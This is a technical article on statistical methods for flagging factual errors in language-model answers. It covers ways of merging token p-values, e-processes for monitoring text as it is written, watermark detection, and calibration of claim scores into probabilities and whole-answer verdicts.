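A weighted version of Bonferroni's rule lets some tokens count more than others. It divides each p-value by its token's weight, where the weights add up to 1, and takes the smallest result. If the token with a p-value of 0.004 has a weight of 0.4, the merged p-value is at most 0.01, compared with 0.024 for equal weights. The weights must not depend on the p-values, which is hard to ensure in text because a relevance score gives high weights to names, and names tend to have low probabilities even in correct claims. Computing each token's p-value only from tokens of the same kind, such as other names, can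 help.

Vovk and Wang note that p-values can be merged in layers. A team can merge the token p-values within each claim, then merge the resulting claim p-values into a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the whole answer is correct. But each layer needs its own correction. If all claims have the same number of tokens, doubling the mean at both levels gives 4 times the overall average, whereas merging all the tokens at once would give only 2 times the average.

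### Heavy-tailed tests

The Cauchy combination and the harmonic mean have become popular because they are meant to have more power than Bonferroni's rule without requiring an estimate of the dependence. Both transform the p-values so that small ones become very large numbers, then average the results. Statisticians call them heavy-tailed tests because the transformed values follow a distribution in which extreme values are common. One extreme value usually dominates the average, so dependence among the other values matters less.

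Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, describe their result as holding under arbitrary dependency structures. Their theorem allows any correlations, but it assumes that each pair of test statistics has a joint normal distribution. It also shows only that the ratio of the real false alarm rate to the nominal one approaches 1 as the nominal level approaches zero, so the two rates can differ at any particular level.

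They do differ at ordinary levels. These are the false alarm rates that Yang and Xue found for 100 p-values:

| Dependence and test | Nominal 5% | Nominal 1% | Nominal 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading from 0.9, Cauchy | 6.4% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| Fading from 0.9, uncorrected harmonic mean | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 for every pair, Cauchy | 8.7% | 1.4% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 for every pair, uncorrected harmonic mean | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.12% |

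With 800 p-values and a correlation of 0.5 for every pair, the false-positive rates at a nominal 5 percent rose to 10.5 percent for the Cauchy test and 11.6 percent for the harmonic mean. These errors are much smaller than Fisher's, but a monitor using either test would still exceed its stated 5 percent rate. Gui, Jiang and Wang found that even with only five p-values at the same correlation, none of the heavy-tailed tests they tried stayed strictly within the nominal 5 percent.

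The uncorrected harmonic mean is too small even for independent p-values. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*. The harmonic mean is never larger than Simes's result, which is exactly uniform for independent p-values, so the harmonic mean falls below every threshold too often. In the example with two suspicious tokens, the harmonic mean is 0.021 and Simes's result is 0.024. Chen and colleagues recommend Simes's rule or the Cauchy combination instead.

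The gain in power depends on whether extreme p-values occur together. Two statistics are asymptotically independent if, when one is extreme, the chance that the other is equally extreme shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. This holds for any two jointly normal statistics that aren't perfectly correlated, even with a correlation of 0.9. Gui, Jiang and Wang prove that, under asymptotic independence, heavy-tailed tests become equivalent to Bonferroni's rule as the nominal level approaches zero. The six-value example already shows this tendency, since keeping only the largest term of the Cauchy combination gives 0.024, the same as Bonferroni's rule. At ordinary levels, the heavy-tailed tests still had somewhat higher power in the simulations, mainly when many statistics carried evidence.

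With stronger dependence, the gain over Bonferroni's rule can remain at any significance level. Gui, Mao and colleagues proved this in 2025 for a broad class of dependence structures. As the level approaches zero, the heavy-tailed tests they recommend keep their nominal false alarm rate. They also have more power than Bonferroni's rule if at least two p-values carry comparably strong evidence and tend to be extreme together. In one simulation, all 100 dependent p-values carried evidence, and the nominal level was 0.5 percent. At some strengths of evidence, the heavy-tailed tests had power close to 1, while Bonferroni's rule had power close to 0. The advantage was modest when only two p-values carried evidence.

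One of their examples, which has a close parallel in text, merges the p-values of single genes into a p-value for each group of genes, where groups share members. If the statistics for single genes are jointly normal and one group's p-value is extremely small, the chance that another group's is too approaches the number of shared genes divided by the size of the larger group. In "Marsh was born in Leeds in 1962", the facts about the city and the year cover five tokens each. They share only "Marsh", "was" and "born", because each has its own "in", so the same formula would give a chance of 3/5. Bonferroni's rule may therefore lose more power than a heavy-tailed test when merging p-values for overlapping claims. This assumes that token statistics behave like the gene statistics in the theorem, which the gene example can't show.

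### P-values that break a rule

The Cauchy combination reacts strongly to p-values near 1 as well as near 0. If the last p-value in the example were 0.999 instead of 0.85, its transformed value would be −318, enough to outweigh the 79.6 from the most suspicious token. The merged p-value would jump from 0.022 to 0.99. This is a practical problem in text because function words are often almost certain. If the software rounds the probabilities of many calibration tokens to 1, a new token with the same rounded probability ties with them for the lowest risk and gets a p-value of exactly 1.

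Stouffer's rule has the same problem. A single p-value of exactly 1 has a z-score of minus infinity and makes the merged p-value 1, whatever the other p-values are. With Fisher's rule, changing 0.85 to 1 raises the merged p-value only from 0.036 to 0.040. Gui, Mao and colleagues recommend versions of the Cauchy test that limit how negative a transformed value can become, such as the truncated Cauchy test. The half-Cauchy test, which uses only positive values, also avoids the problem.

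P-values that can take only a few values cause a milder error. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) simulated merging 20 such p-values from yes-or-no outcomes in medical trials. A merged p-value should average 0.5 when the null hypothesis is true, but Stouffer's method averaged 0.99 and Fisher's 0.72, so both would miss real effects. Ranking tokens against a large calibration set gives p-values with much finer steps, so ties are the main concern for text.

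P-values based on a wrong distribution can be too small, and no merging rule corrects that. Yang and Xue discuss heavy-tailed statistics that an analyst treats as normal. Suppose the chance of exceeding x is 1/x². The normal curve would give a statistic of 3.09 a p-value of 0.001, although values that high occur about 10 percent of the time. Surprisal can also have a long upper tail, so a team shouldn't use a normal curve to convert it into p-values. Ranking a token's surprisal against those of correct tokens avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it requires a large calibration set.

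### Choosing a merging rule

Most of this advice rests on theory and on simulations with normal or t-distributed statistics, not on tests with token p-values. Two studies come close to such tests. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined four detectors for a prompt, using ranked thresholds that amounted to Hommel's rule with a coefficient tuned on data. Villani and colleagues compared 44 ways of summarising token entropies in short answers. A combination of the mean and the maximum, which covers both spread-out and concentrated evidence, had the best average rank. They tested ranking and left long answers to future work.

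If a team has no reason to expect either pattern of evidence, Hommel's rule or its improved version is a reasonable compromise. As with calibration, the team should choose the rule before seeing the p-values.

| Situation | Rule | Support for using it on text |
|---|---|---|
| Enough labelled claims for calibration | Any rule as a score, ranked among correct claims | Valid for exchangeable claims; studies on text compare the scores |
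| One or two suspicious tokens, unknown dependence | Bonferroni | Theory only |
| Several suspicious tokens, unknown dependence | Hommel or the grid harmonic function | Theory; Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested a tuned form of Hommel's rule on detectors, not tokens |
| Weak evidence in almost every token, unknown dependence | Twice the arithmetic mean | Theory only; low power |
| Weak evidence in many tokens, well-estimated correlations, level near 5% | Stouffer with √v, or Fisher with the Kost–McDermott correction | Theory and simulations; untested on tokens |
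| Several detectors that tend to react together, very strict level | Truncated or half-Cauchy | Theory, simulations and genetic data; untested on text |
| Features that are independent by design | Fisher | *You've Changed* uses it to detect modified models, not false claims |

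## Using e-values and monitoring an answer as it is written

Rules for merging p-values take a finished list of them. Monitoring an answer while the model is writing it is harder, because the monitor checks the evidence repeatedly and stops at the first alarm. E-values allow these repeated checks and are easier to merge than p-values. They have low power, but labelled examples can partly fix this.

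### Bets, likelihood ratios and calibrators

Likelihood ratios are the standard example of e-values, the payouts of one-dollar bets that return at most one dollar on average under the null hypothesis. Suppose a risk score s has density f(s) among correct claims and g(s) among wrong ones. For a correct claim, the expected value of the ratio g(s)/f(s) is at most

$$\int \frac{g(s)}{f(s)}\, f(s)\, ds = \int g(s)\, ds = 1,$$

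so the ratio is an e-value for the null hypothesis "this claim is correct". If 1 percent of correct claims and 20 percent of wrong ones score above some threshold, the bet pays 0.20/0.01 = 20 for a score above it and 0.80/0.99 = 0.81 for a score below it.

A calibrator is a decreasing function that converts any p-value into an e-value. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, show that a decreasing, non-negative function is a calibrator exactly when the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. For example, 0.5/√p is a calibrator because its area is exactly 1. An e-value e can be converted into a p-value by taking 1/e, capped at 1, and no other valid conversion gives a smaller p-value. A test at the 5 percent level therefore needs an e-value of at least 20.

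### Averages and products

The average of e-values is always an e-value. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms depend on each other, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_1+\dots+E_K}{K}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[E_1]+\dots+\mathbb{E}[E_K]}{K} \le 1.$$

The same holds for a weighted average if the weights sum to 1 and the team fixes them in advance. An average of e-values needs no correction factor, whereas the mean of p-values needs a factor of 2.

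Products need a stronger condition. Two copies of a bet that pays 20 dollars with probability 1/20 have a product of 400 with probability 1/20, which is 20 dollars on average. The product is valid if each e-value is valid given everything before it, meaning that its expected value under the null is at most 1 whatever the earlier results were. Let M<sub>t</sub> be the product of the first t e-values, with M<sub>0</sub> = 1. Then

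$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \text{past}] = M_{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[E_t \mid \text{past}] \le M_{t-1}.$$

Averaging over all possible pasts gives E[M<sub>t</sub>] ≤ E[M<sub>t−1</sub>], and repeating this back to the start gives E[M<sub>t</sub>] ≤ 1. In betting terms, the monitor is like a gambler who stakes all their winnings on each new token.

When nothing is known about the dependence between e-values, Vovk and Wang prove that the mean is essentially the best merging rule that treats them all alike. Any other such rule can exceed the mean only when its result is at most 1, which is no evidence against the null. Suppose such a rule turned some list of e-values into a number b above both 1 and the list's mean. Let a be the larger of 1 and the mean. Imagine bets that, with probability 1/a, pay the values on the list in random order, and otherwise all pay nothing. Each bet pays at most one dollar on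 average, so each is valid. But the merged bet pays at least b/a on average, which is more than one dollar, so the rule is not valid.

### The six p-values again

The table converts the six token p-values from the earlier example with the calibrator 0.5/√p.

| P-value | E-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 7.91 | 7.91 |
| 0.03 | 2.89 | 22.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.79 | 18.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 12.2 |
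| 0.70 | 0.60 | 7.27 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 | 3.94 |

The mean is 2.23 and the final product is 3.94, both far below 20. They convert to p-values of 0.45 and 0.25, while Bonferroni's rule gave 0.024 for the same tokens.

Most of this loss comes from the calibrator, which spreads its stake over all possible p-values. It turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of 2.24, and a single p-value must be 0.000625 or lower to give an e-value of at least 20. Other calibrators have the form κp<sup>κ−1</sup>, with κ between 0 and 1. Even the best κ for the p-value of 0.004 would give only 16.7, and choosing κ after seeing the p-value would make the e-value invalid.

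The loss of power comes from the choice of bet, not from averaging. Suppose each token's bet pays 120 dollars if its p-value is at most 0.05/6 and nothing otherwise. The first token's bet then pays 120 dollars and the others pay nothing, so the mean is exactly 20 and the monitor flags the claim. This bet is Bonferroni's test in another form. It has more power here because it puts the whole stake on the one p-value cutoff that matters for a 5 percent test.

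The four ordinary tokens together multiply the product by 0.17, which cancels most of the gain from the first two. The product does much better when every token carries some evidence. Six p-values of 0.08 give e-values with a product of 30.5 but a mean of 1.77.

A likelihood ratio fitted to labelled scores can reduce both losses. Suppose labelled claims show that 3 percent of tokens in correct claims have a p-value of 0.03 or less, compared with 20 percent of tokens in wrong claims. The ratio is then 0.20/0.03 = 6.67 for such a token and 0.80/0.97 = 0.82 for any other. The product over the six tokens is 20.6, just enough to flag the claim. Ordinary tokens lower this product less because most tokens in wrong claims are ordinary too. The rates are invented, and a real team would have to estimate them from other claims before looking at this one. The mean of the six ratios is still only 2.77,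 so the gain depends on the condition that makes products valid.

### Checking after every token

Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the token scores of a correct answer are independent and normally distributed, and a monitor recomputes a two-sided p-value for their sum after each token. At a nominal 5 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent by the tenth token and 37 percent by the hundredth. If the text never ended, a false alarm would be certain. This happens because each p-value is valid at a length fixed in advance, but the length at which the monitor stops depends on the scores.

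An e-process avoids this. It is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at whatever moment one stops, and the running product M<sub>t</sub> is one if each factor is valid given the past. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever gets high under the null:

$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

If monitoring stops when M<sub>t</sub> first reaches 1/α, or at the end of the answer if it never does, the final value is an e-value, so its average is at most 1. A non-negative number with an average of at most 1 can be 1/α or more at most a fraction α of the time. A monitor at the 5 percent level can therefore check after every token and raise an alarm as soon as M<sub>t</sub> reaches 20.

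In the table, the running product reaches 22.8 at the second token. A monitor that read the tokens in that order would have raised an alarm there, although the final product is only 3.94. If the suspicious tokens came last, the product would fall to 0.17 before rising to 3.94, and there would be no alarm. Ville's inequality applies to both orders because it limits the chance of an alarm at any point. The peak of 22.8 isn't an e-value, but 1/22.8 = 0.044 is a valid p-value.

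For factual errors, the condition on the past is hard to meet. Suppose that one correct answer in ten is about an unusual topic, and that each token's e-value averages 2 in those answers and 0.89 in the rest. The average over all correct answers is 1, so each e-value is valid by itself. But after ten tokens, the product averages 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 on the unusual topics and about 103 overall. A monitor that relied on Ville's inequality would raise false alarms on most of the correct answers about unusual topics.

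### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) deals with dependence by modelling the whole sequence of scores. It monitors agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a series of actions. After each action, a second model called a verifier scores the run so far. The null hypothesis is that the run will end with a correct output.

The evidence after step t is the ratio of two densities for all the scores so far, one for failed runs and one for successful runs. If both densities were known, this ratio would be an e-process, and on failed runs its logarithm would grow faster on average than that of any other e-process. In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues train a logistic regression for each step to predict failure from the scores up to that step, and then use Bayes' rule:

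$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t)}{P(\text{success} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

If 20 percent of runs fail and the regression gives this run a 60 percent chance of failure, the ratio is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The guarantee comes instead from a separate calibration set of labelled runs. The method records the highest value that the estimated ratio reached in each successful run and sets the threshold near the top of these maxima. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, the false alarm rate is then at most α. This argument works for any running score, so the theory of e-values only guides the choice of score.

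For an overall limit of 5 percent, the researchers would set α to 4.5 percent and δ to 0.5 percent. A finite threshold then requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

They tested three agents on six sets of questions in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, using 20 percent of the data for calibration. E-valuator stayed within the permitted false alarm rate on every dataset. These are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, at a permitted rate of 40 percent:

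| Monitor | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Density ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last two rows compare monitors with different false alarm rates, so the density ratio may not be as much better than the raw score as it looks. The raw score's false alarm rate was less than a third of the 40 percent allowed. One possible reason is that the verifier on this dataset wrote its probabilities as text. If it used only a few round numbers, many runs would have tied, and no threshold could have brought the rate close to 40 percent.

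Stopping failed runs early also saves computation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator kept 86 percent of the agent's original accuracy while using 84 percent of the tokens. The other monitors needed more than 98 percent of the tokens for comparable accuracy.

### A single threshold does about as well

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The monitor therefore judges an answer by its lowest score so far. The researchers set the threshold using the lowest score of each correct answer in a calibration set, much as one would to compute a conformal p-value. One version limits the false alarm rate on average over calibration sets, and a stricter version limits it for most calibration sets.

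They first monitored solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 percent of them, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26 percent. The scores came from a model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. The strict single threshold and E-valuator had about the same power. Among the wrong answers that each monitor caught, the single threshold raised its alarm about halfway through, and E-valuator raised its alarm much later. The timing comparison is imperfect because the monitors didn't catch the same answers.

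The study also ran E-valuator with Ville's threshold of 1/α. On Mistral's answers, this version exceeded the permitted rate when that rate was set at 5 or 10 percent, the levels most teams would want. It had the highest power at such strict limits only because it exceeded them.

On harmful outputs, the design with the most power depended on the dataset. E-valuator with a calibrated threshold had the most power on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and the single threshold had the most on a dataset whose verifier had been trained for that task. Power depended more on the verifier than on the monitor. It was close to 100 percent with the specially trained verifier and stayed below 80 percent with a general one.

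A sequential test can't make up for a weak score. In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's score for each of Mistral's reasoning steps with the lowest token log-probability in that step. At a permitted false alarm rate of about 30 percent, every monitor's power fell from over 90 percent to around 50 percent. Measures that use the full distribution over tokens did no better.

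The two studies differ on how much a density ratio adds to a calibrated threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues found lower power for the raw score on every dataset, including mathematics, so tied scores can't fully explain the difference. The density ratio may add less when the verifier is better. A team should therefore start with the single threshold and use the ratio only if it catches more errors at the same false alarm rate.

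Both studies label a run only by its final result, so in a long biography, an alarm at the third claim would count as a success even if the only mistake was in the ninth. Neither study shows that these monitors can identify which claim is wrong.

### Information lift and what it certifies

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, use an e-process for a different decision: when a model has written enough. They compare the full model with a weakened version, which might lack the retrieved documents or the worked examples. The information lift of a token is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, P/S, with negative values set to 0 and large ones capped. The rule keeps a running estimate μ̂ of the average lift and v̂ of its variance, multiplies the factors

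$$\exp\left(\lambda(X_t-\hat\mu_t)-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\hat v_t\right)$$

for several values of λ, and stops the model when the average of these products reaches a threshold. Here X<sub>t</sub> is the lift of token t.

High lift shows that the extra information made the model more confident, but the answer can still be false. For example, a model wrote that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the rule certified this false answer as sufficient. Across six benchmarks, 13 to 23 percent of the answers had high lift and were wrong. Shihab and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover factual errors.

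The guarantee of sufficiency is also doubtful. The paper's theorem about restarting the process bounds the probability of ever crossing the threshold by δ, so with δ at 10 percent, the rule should stop at most one answer in ten. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 88 percent of answers had high lift and only 1.6 percent ran out of time, so most must have crossed the threshold. The products therefore can't have been e-processes for the text the model wrote. A useful guarantee would need a null hypothesis such as "this answer is not yet sufficient" and a proof that lift stays low when that hypothesis is true. The paper gives no proof of its main theorem, on which the proofs of its other results rely.

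The running average also lags behind when lift is rising. If the expected lift grows by 0.1 per token and the average gives each new token a weight of 0.2, the estimate soon trails by 0.5. The process then counts a surplus of 0.5 at every token, even though each lift equals its expected value. The pseudocode also includes the current token in the estimate, although the text requires an estimate based only on earlier tokens.

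In the experiments, a stop counted as premature if the answer later changed or the sentence was incomplete. The share of premature stops averaged 13.1 percent without safety factors, above the 10 percent target, and 8.4 percent with them. The evidence that the factors work is empirical and comes from these benchmarks, so a team would need to check them on its own data.

Without the adjustments to the lift, the product of P/S over the tokens would be a simple e-process. This product is a likelihood ratio, so it is valid for the null hypothesis that the weakened model wrote the text. But nobody needs to test that hypothesis, since the full model wrote it.

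### Watermarks, where the null distribution is known

Watermark detection shows how well e-processes work when the null distribution is known. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. In the Gumbel-max scheme, a secret key and the preceding text determine a pseudo-random number U<sub>w</sub> between 0 and 1 for every token w in the vocabulary. The model then writes the token with the highest value of ln(U<sub>w</sub>)/P<sub>w</sub>, where P<sub>w</sub> is the token's probability. Each token still appears with its normal probability, but the tokens the model writes tend to have high values of U<sub>w</sub>.

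The null hypothesis is that the text has no watermark. A detector with the key looks up each token's number Y. A human writer doesn't know these numbers, so Y is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever came before, and 1 − Y is an exact p-value. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, use a calibrator to convert each p-value into an e-value, then multiply the e-values. They can choose the calibrator for each token based on the earlier tokens, because the next Y is still uniform under the null.

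The strength of the evidence depends on how much choice the model had. If two tokens were equally likely, Y has density 2y in watermarked text, so a Y of 0.9 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If only one token was possible, Y is uniform with or without a watermark, and the ratio is 1. Su and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of an e-value can't exceed the entropy of the model's choice, whatever the watermark. For two equally likely tokens, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69. The logarithm of the ratio based on Y alone averages 0.19, so it would take about 16 such tokens for the product of their ratios to reach 20.

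The experiments used simulated data and text from a small open model, OPT-1.3B. When the tests were run after every token, only the e-processes kept false alarms within the limit. The standard tests add up a score for each token, and their false alarms rose quickly. Some standard tests detected more watermarks at a fixed length, but the difference was usually small, and in some settings the e-process detected more. At low temperature, the standard tests missed slightly more watermarks as texts grew longer, because predictable tokens added noise to the sum.

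A monitor for factual errors has to learn the distribution of correct claims' scores from labelled examples, because no secret key determines that distribution.

### Thresholds lower than Ville's

Ville's inequality holds for every e-process, so the threshold it gives is often higher than a particular e-process needs. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent, it gives a threshold of 20. With a single p-value and the calibrator 0.5/√p, the false alarm rate at that threshold is only 0.06 percent. A threshold of 2.24 would give a rate of 5 percent and be equivalent to the original p-value test.

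Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, find such thresholds by running the same process B times on data for which the null hypothesis is true. They record the highest value in each run and sort these maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold is the maximum with rank (1 − α)(B + 1), rounded up, which is the 950th for 999 runs and a 5 percent limit. If the new run is exchangeable with the others, its maximum has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, for the same reason that a conformal p-value is valid.

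Using the lower threshold requires a maximum length fixed in advance and a supply of null runs. For watermarks, a computer can generate as many null runs as the team wants, and Ding and colleagues report that the lower threshold improved detection without any change to the e-process. For factual errors, someone has to check a complete answer and find it correct before it can serve as a null run.

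| Threshold for the running score | Requirements | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ville's 1/α | An exact e-process | At most α, for text of any length |
| Ranked maxima, as in Ding and colleagues | Null runs and a maximum length | At most α on average over calibration sets |
| Ranked maxima with a margin, as in Sadhuka and colleagues | More null runs | At most α for a chosen share of calibration sets |

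The same work suggests a way to notice when a calibration set has gone out of date. The null hypothesis is that the scores in a stream are exchangeable. A monitor computes a p-value for each new score from its rank among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. Under the null hypothesis, these p-values are independent and uniform, so the monitor can bet against it without labels. One method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and bets that new p-values will fall where earlier ones did. With four bins, if six of the first eight p-values fell in the lowest bin, a ninth in that bin would multiply the evidence by 2.6. Because claims in the same answer resemble each other, the stream should contain one score per answer. An alarm would show that the scores have changed, but only new labels could show whether the false alarm rate has changed.

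The main obstacle for long answers is collecting enough labeled examples that are entirely correct. In the 50 biographies from the small model that Srey and colleagues studied, fewer than half the claims were correct, so entirely correct answers must have been rare. A team would struggle to collect the 116 correct answers that E-valuator needs for a 5 percent limit, but it could instead treat each claim as a separate run, with its own null hypothesis and calibration scores from correct claims.

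## From claim scores to probabilities and a verdict on the whole answer

P-values and e-processes limit how often a monitor raises false alarms, but they don't give the chance that a claim is right. To estimate that chance, a team uses labelled claims to fit a curve that turns scores into probabilities. The team can then combine the probabilities into a verdict on the whole answer, using a formula that depends on what the reader wants to know.

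### Four ways to calibrate a score

Let c be a claim's score, scaled between 0 and 1, where higher values mean less risk. Its log-odds are logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and the function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Method | Calibrated probability | What the team fits | Labelled claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(c) / T) | One number, T | Dozens |
| Platt scaling | σ(a · logit(c) + b) | Two numbers, a and b | About 100, at least 10 of them wrong |
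| Histogram binning | Share of correct claims in the same score range | One number per bin | About 100 per bin |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls as c rises | As many steps as the data support | About 1,000 |

The last column gives rules of thumb. For example, if 80 of the 100 claims in a bin are correct, the bin's probability of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.08. A team needs more labelled claims if they come from only a few answers.

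The T in temperature scaling has the same mathematical role as the temperature used to generate text, but a team fits it afterwards to claim scores. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, where the log-odds are 0, because dividing log-odds by a positive T doesn't change their sign. This makes it a poor choice for products of token probabilities. A seven-token claim has a product above 0.5 only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above about 0.91, so many correct claims start below 0.5 and would stay there.

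Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = 2.5, the false claim about Marsh goes from a product of 0.034 to a probability of 0.70, and the true one from 0.038 to 0.71. Both values are now plausible, but they are still almost equal. The ranking stays the same as long as a is positive, which it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). A negative a would mean that higher scores went with more errors in the calibration set.

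Isotonic regression sorts the calibration claims by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower share of correct claims. Suppose four groups of 20 claims each, ordered from lowest to highest score, are 50, 70, 60 and 90 percent correct. The method merges the middle two and gives all 40 of their claims a probability of 0.65. Beta calibration fits a more flexible formula than Platt scaling. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) tests it alongside temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

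With enough data, the choice among the flexible methods matters little. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) calibrated the product of answer-token probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics questions. In three comparisons, isotonic regression produced ECEs of 0.054, 0.065 and 0.022, while a version of Platt scaling that fitted only a temperature produced 0.080, 0.045 and 0.083. The margins of error overlapped each time, and both methods removed at least half of the original error.

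A curve or threshold fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. Bouchard and colleagues chose a threshold for a claim score on science and geography questions and applied it to biographies written by Llama 4. Its F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and the share of correct claims accepted, was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for a threshold fitted to biographies. Accepting every claim would also have given an F1 of about 0.81, because 69 percent of the claims were correct.

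### A test of claim-level calibration

In August 2026, Abbasli and colleagues tested whether confidence is better calibrated when a method scores claims instead of whole answers. They used TriviaQA, with 12,000 training and 1,500 test questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini divided each answer into claims of at most 15 words, usually three to six per answer. In a manual check of 50 examples, extraction errors affected roughly one claim in ten.

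Each claim's confidence combined two signals:

$$\text{confidence} = \alpha \cdot \text{agreement} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{verification}.$$

Agreement is the share of other sampled answers that contain the claim. For the three open models, verification is the geometric mean of the claim's token probabilities. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the researchers instead used the confidence the models stated in words, converted to numbers. Where possible, they tuned α on held-out data.

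The table compares the resulting ECE with the ECE of a single confidence for the whole answer. The whole-answer figures use temperature scaling, except for DeepSeek-R1, where they use the model's stated confidence. The study also included GPT-4 but reports no claim-level result for it.

| ECE | TriviaQA, whole answer | TriviaQA, claims | TruthfulQA, whole answer | TruthfulQA, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
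| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.066 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.325 | 0.066 |

Claim-level scoring was clearly better in two of the ten comparisons. In both, the tuned α was 1, so the whole gain came from agreement between sampled answers. Claim-level scoring did worse for the open models on both datasets. Token probabilities affected the final scores only for these models, and not on TruthfulQA, where their α was also 1.

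Even the best result is mixed. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the claim-level score had a lower AUROC than the whole-answer score (0.62 against 0.77). Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was also worse (0.21 against 0.17). Some other figures are inconsistent. Platt scaling appears to lower Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.547 to 0.417, but a rising Platt curve would leave it unchanged and a falling one would give 0.453.

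The study therefore doesn't show that the mean token log-probability of a claim is well calibrated.

### Choosing a question for the verdict

Suppose an answer has n claims, and claim i has a calibrated probability p<sub>i</sub> of being right. Several verdicts are possible:

| Question | Rule | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Is every claim right? | Product, $\prod_i p_i$ | Independent errors |
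| How many claims are wrong? | Sum of error probabilities, $\sum_i (1-p_i)$ | None |
| What share of the claims is right? | Mean, $\frac1n\sum_i p_i$ | None |
| How doubtful is the weakest claim? | Minimum, $\min_i p_i$ | None |
| How much harm might the errors do? | Weighted loss, $\sum_i L_i(1-p_i)$ | None, if harms add up |

In the last row, L<sub>i</sub> is the harm done if claim i is wrong. Suppose a medical answer gives the year of a drug's approval, with a 0.70 probability of being correct, and its dose, with a probability of 0.97. A reader using the minimum would check the year first. But if a wrong year has a harm of 1 and a wrong dose has a harm of 100, the expected losses are 0.3 for the year and 3 for the dose, so the dose needs checking first.

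A reader who cares only about serious errors can add up the error probabilities of the claims where an error would be serious. The chance of at least one serious error is at most this sum, whether or not the errors are independent. If three such claims have probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99 of being correct, that chance is at most 5 percent.

### Twenty claims at 95 percent

Suppose an answer has 20 claims and each is 95 percent likely to be right. The expected number of errors is 20 × 0.05 = 1, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 claims are right is a different matter. If errors are independent, it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 percent. Without that assumption, *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives the limits

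$$\max\Bigl\{0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Bigr\}\ \le\ P(\text{all right})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

Here the sum of the probabilities is 19 and n − 1 is also 19, so the chance lies anywhere between 0 and 95 percent. Both extremes can occur:

| How errors occur | All 20 right | Three or more wrong | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one random claim is wrong in every answer | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Errors are independent | 36% | 8% | 1 |
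| One answer in ten is on a difficult subject | 60% | 10% | 1 |
| All claims are right together or wrong together | 95% | 5% | 1 |

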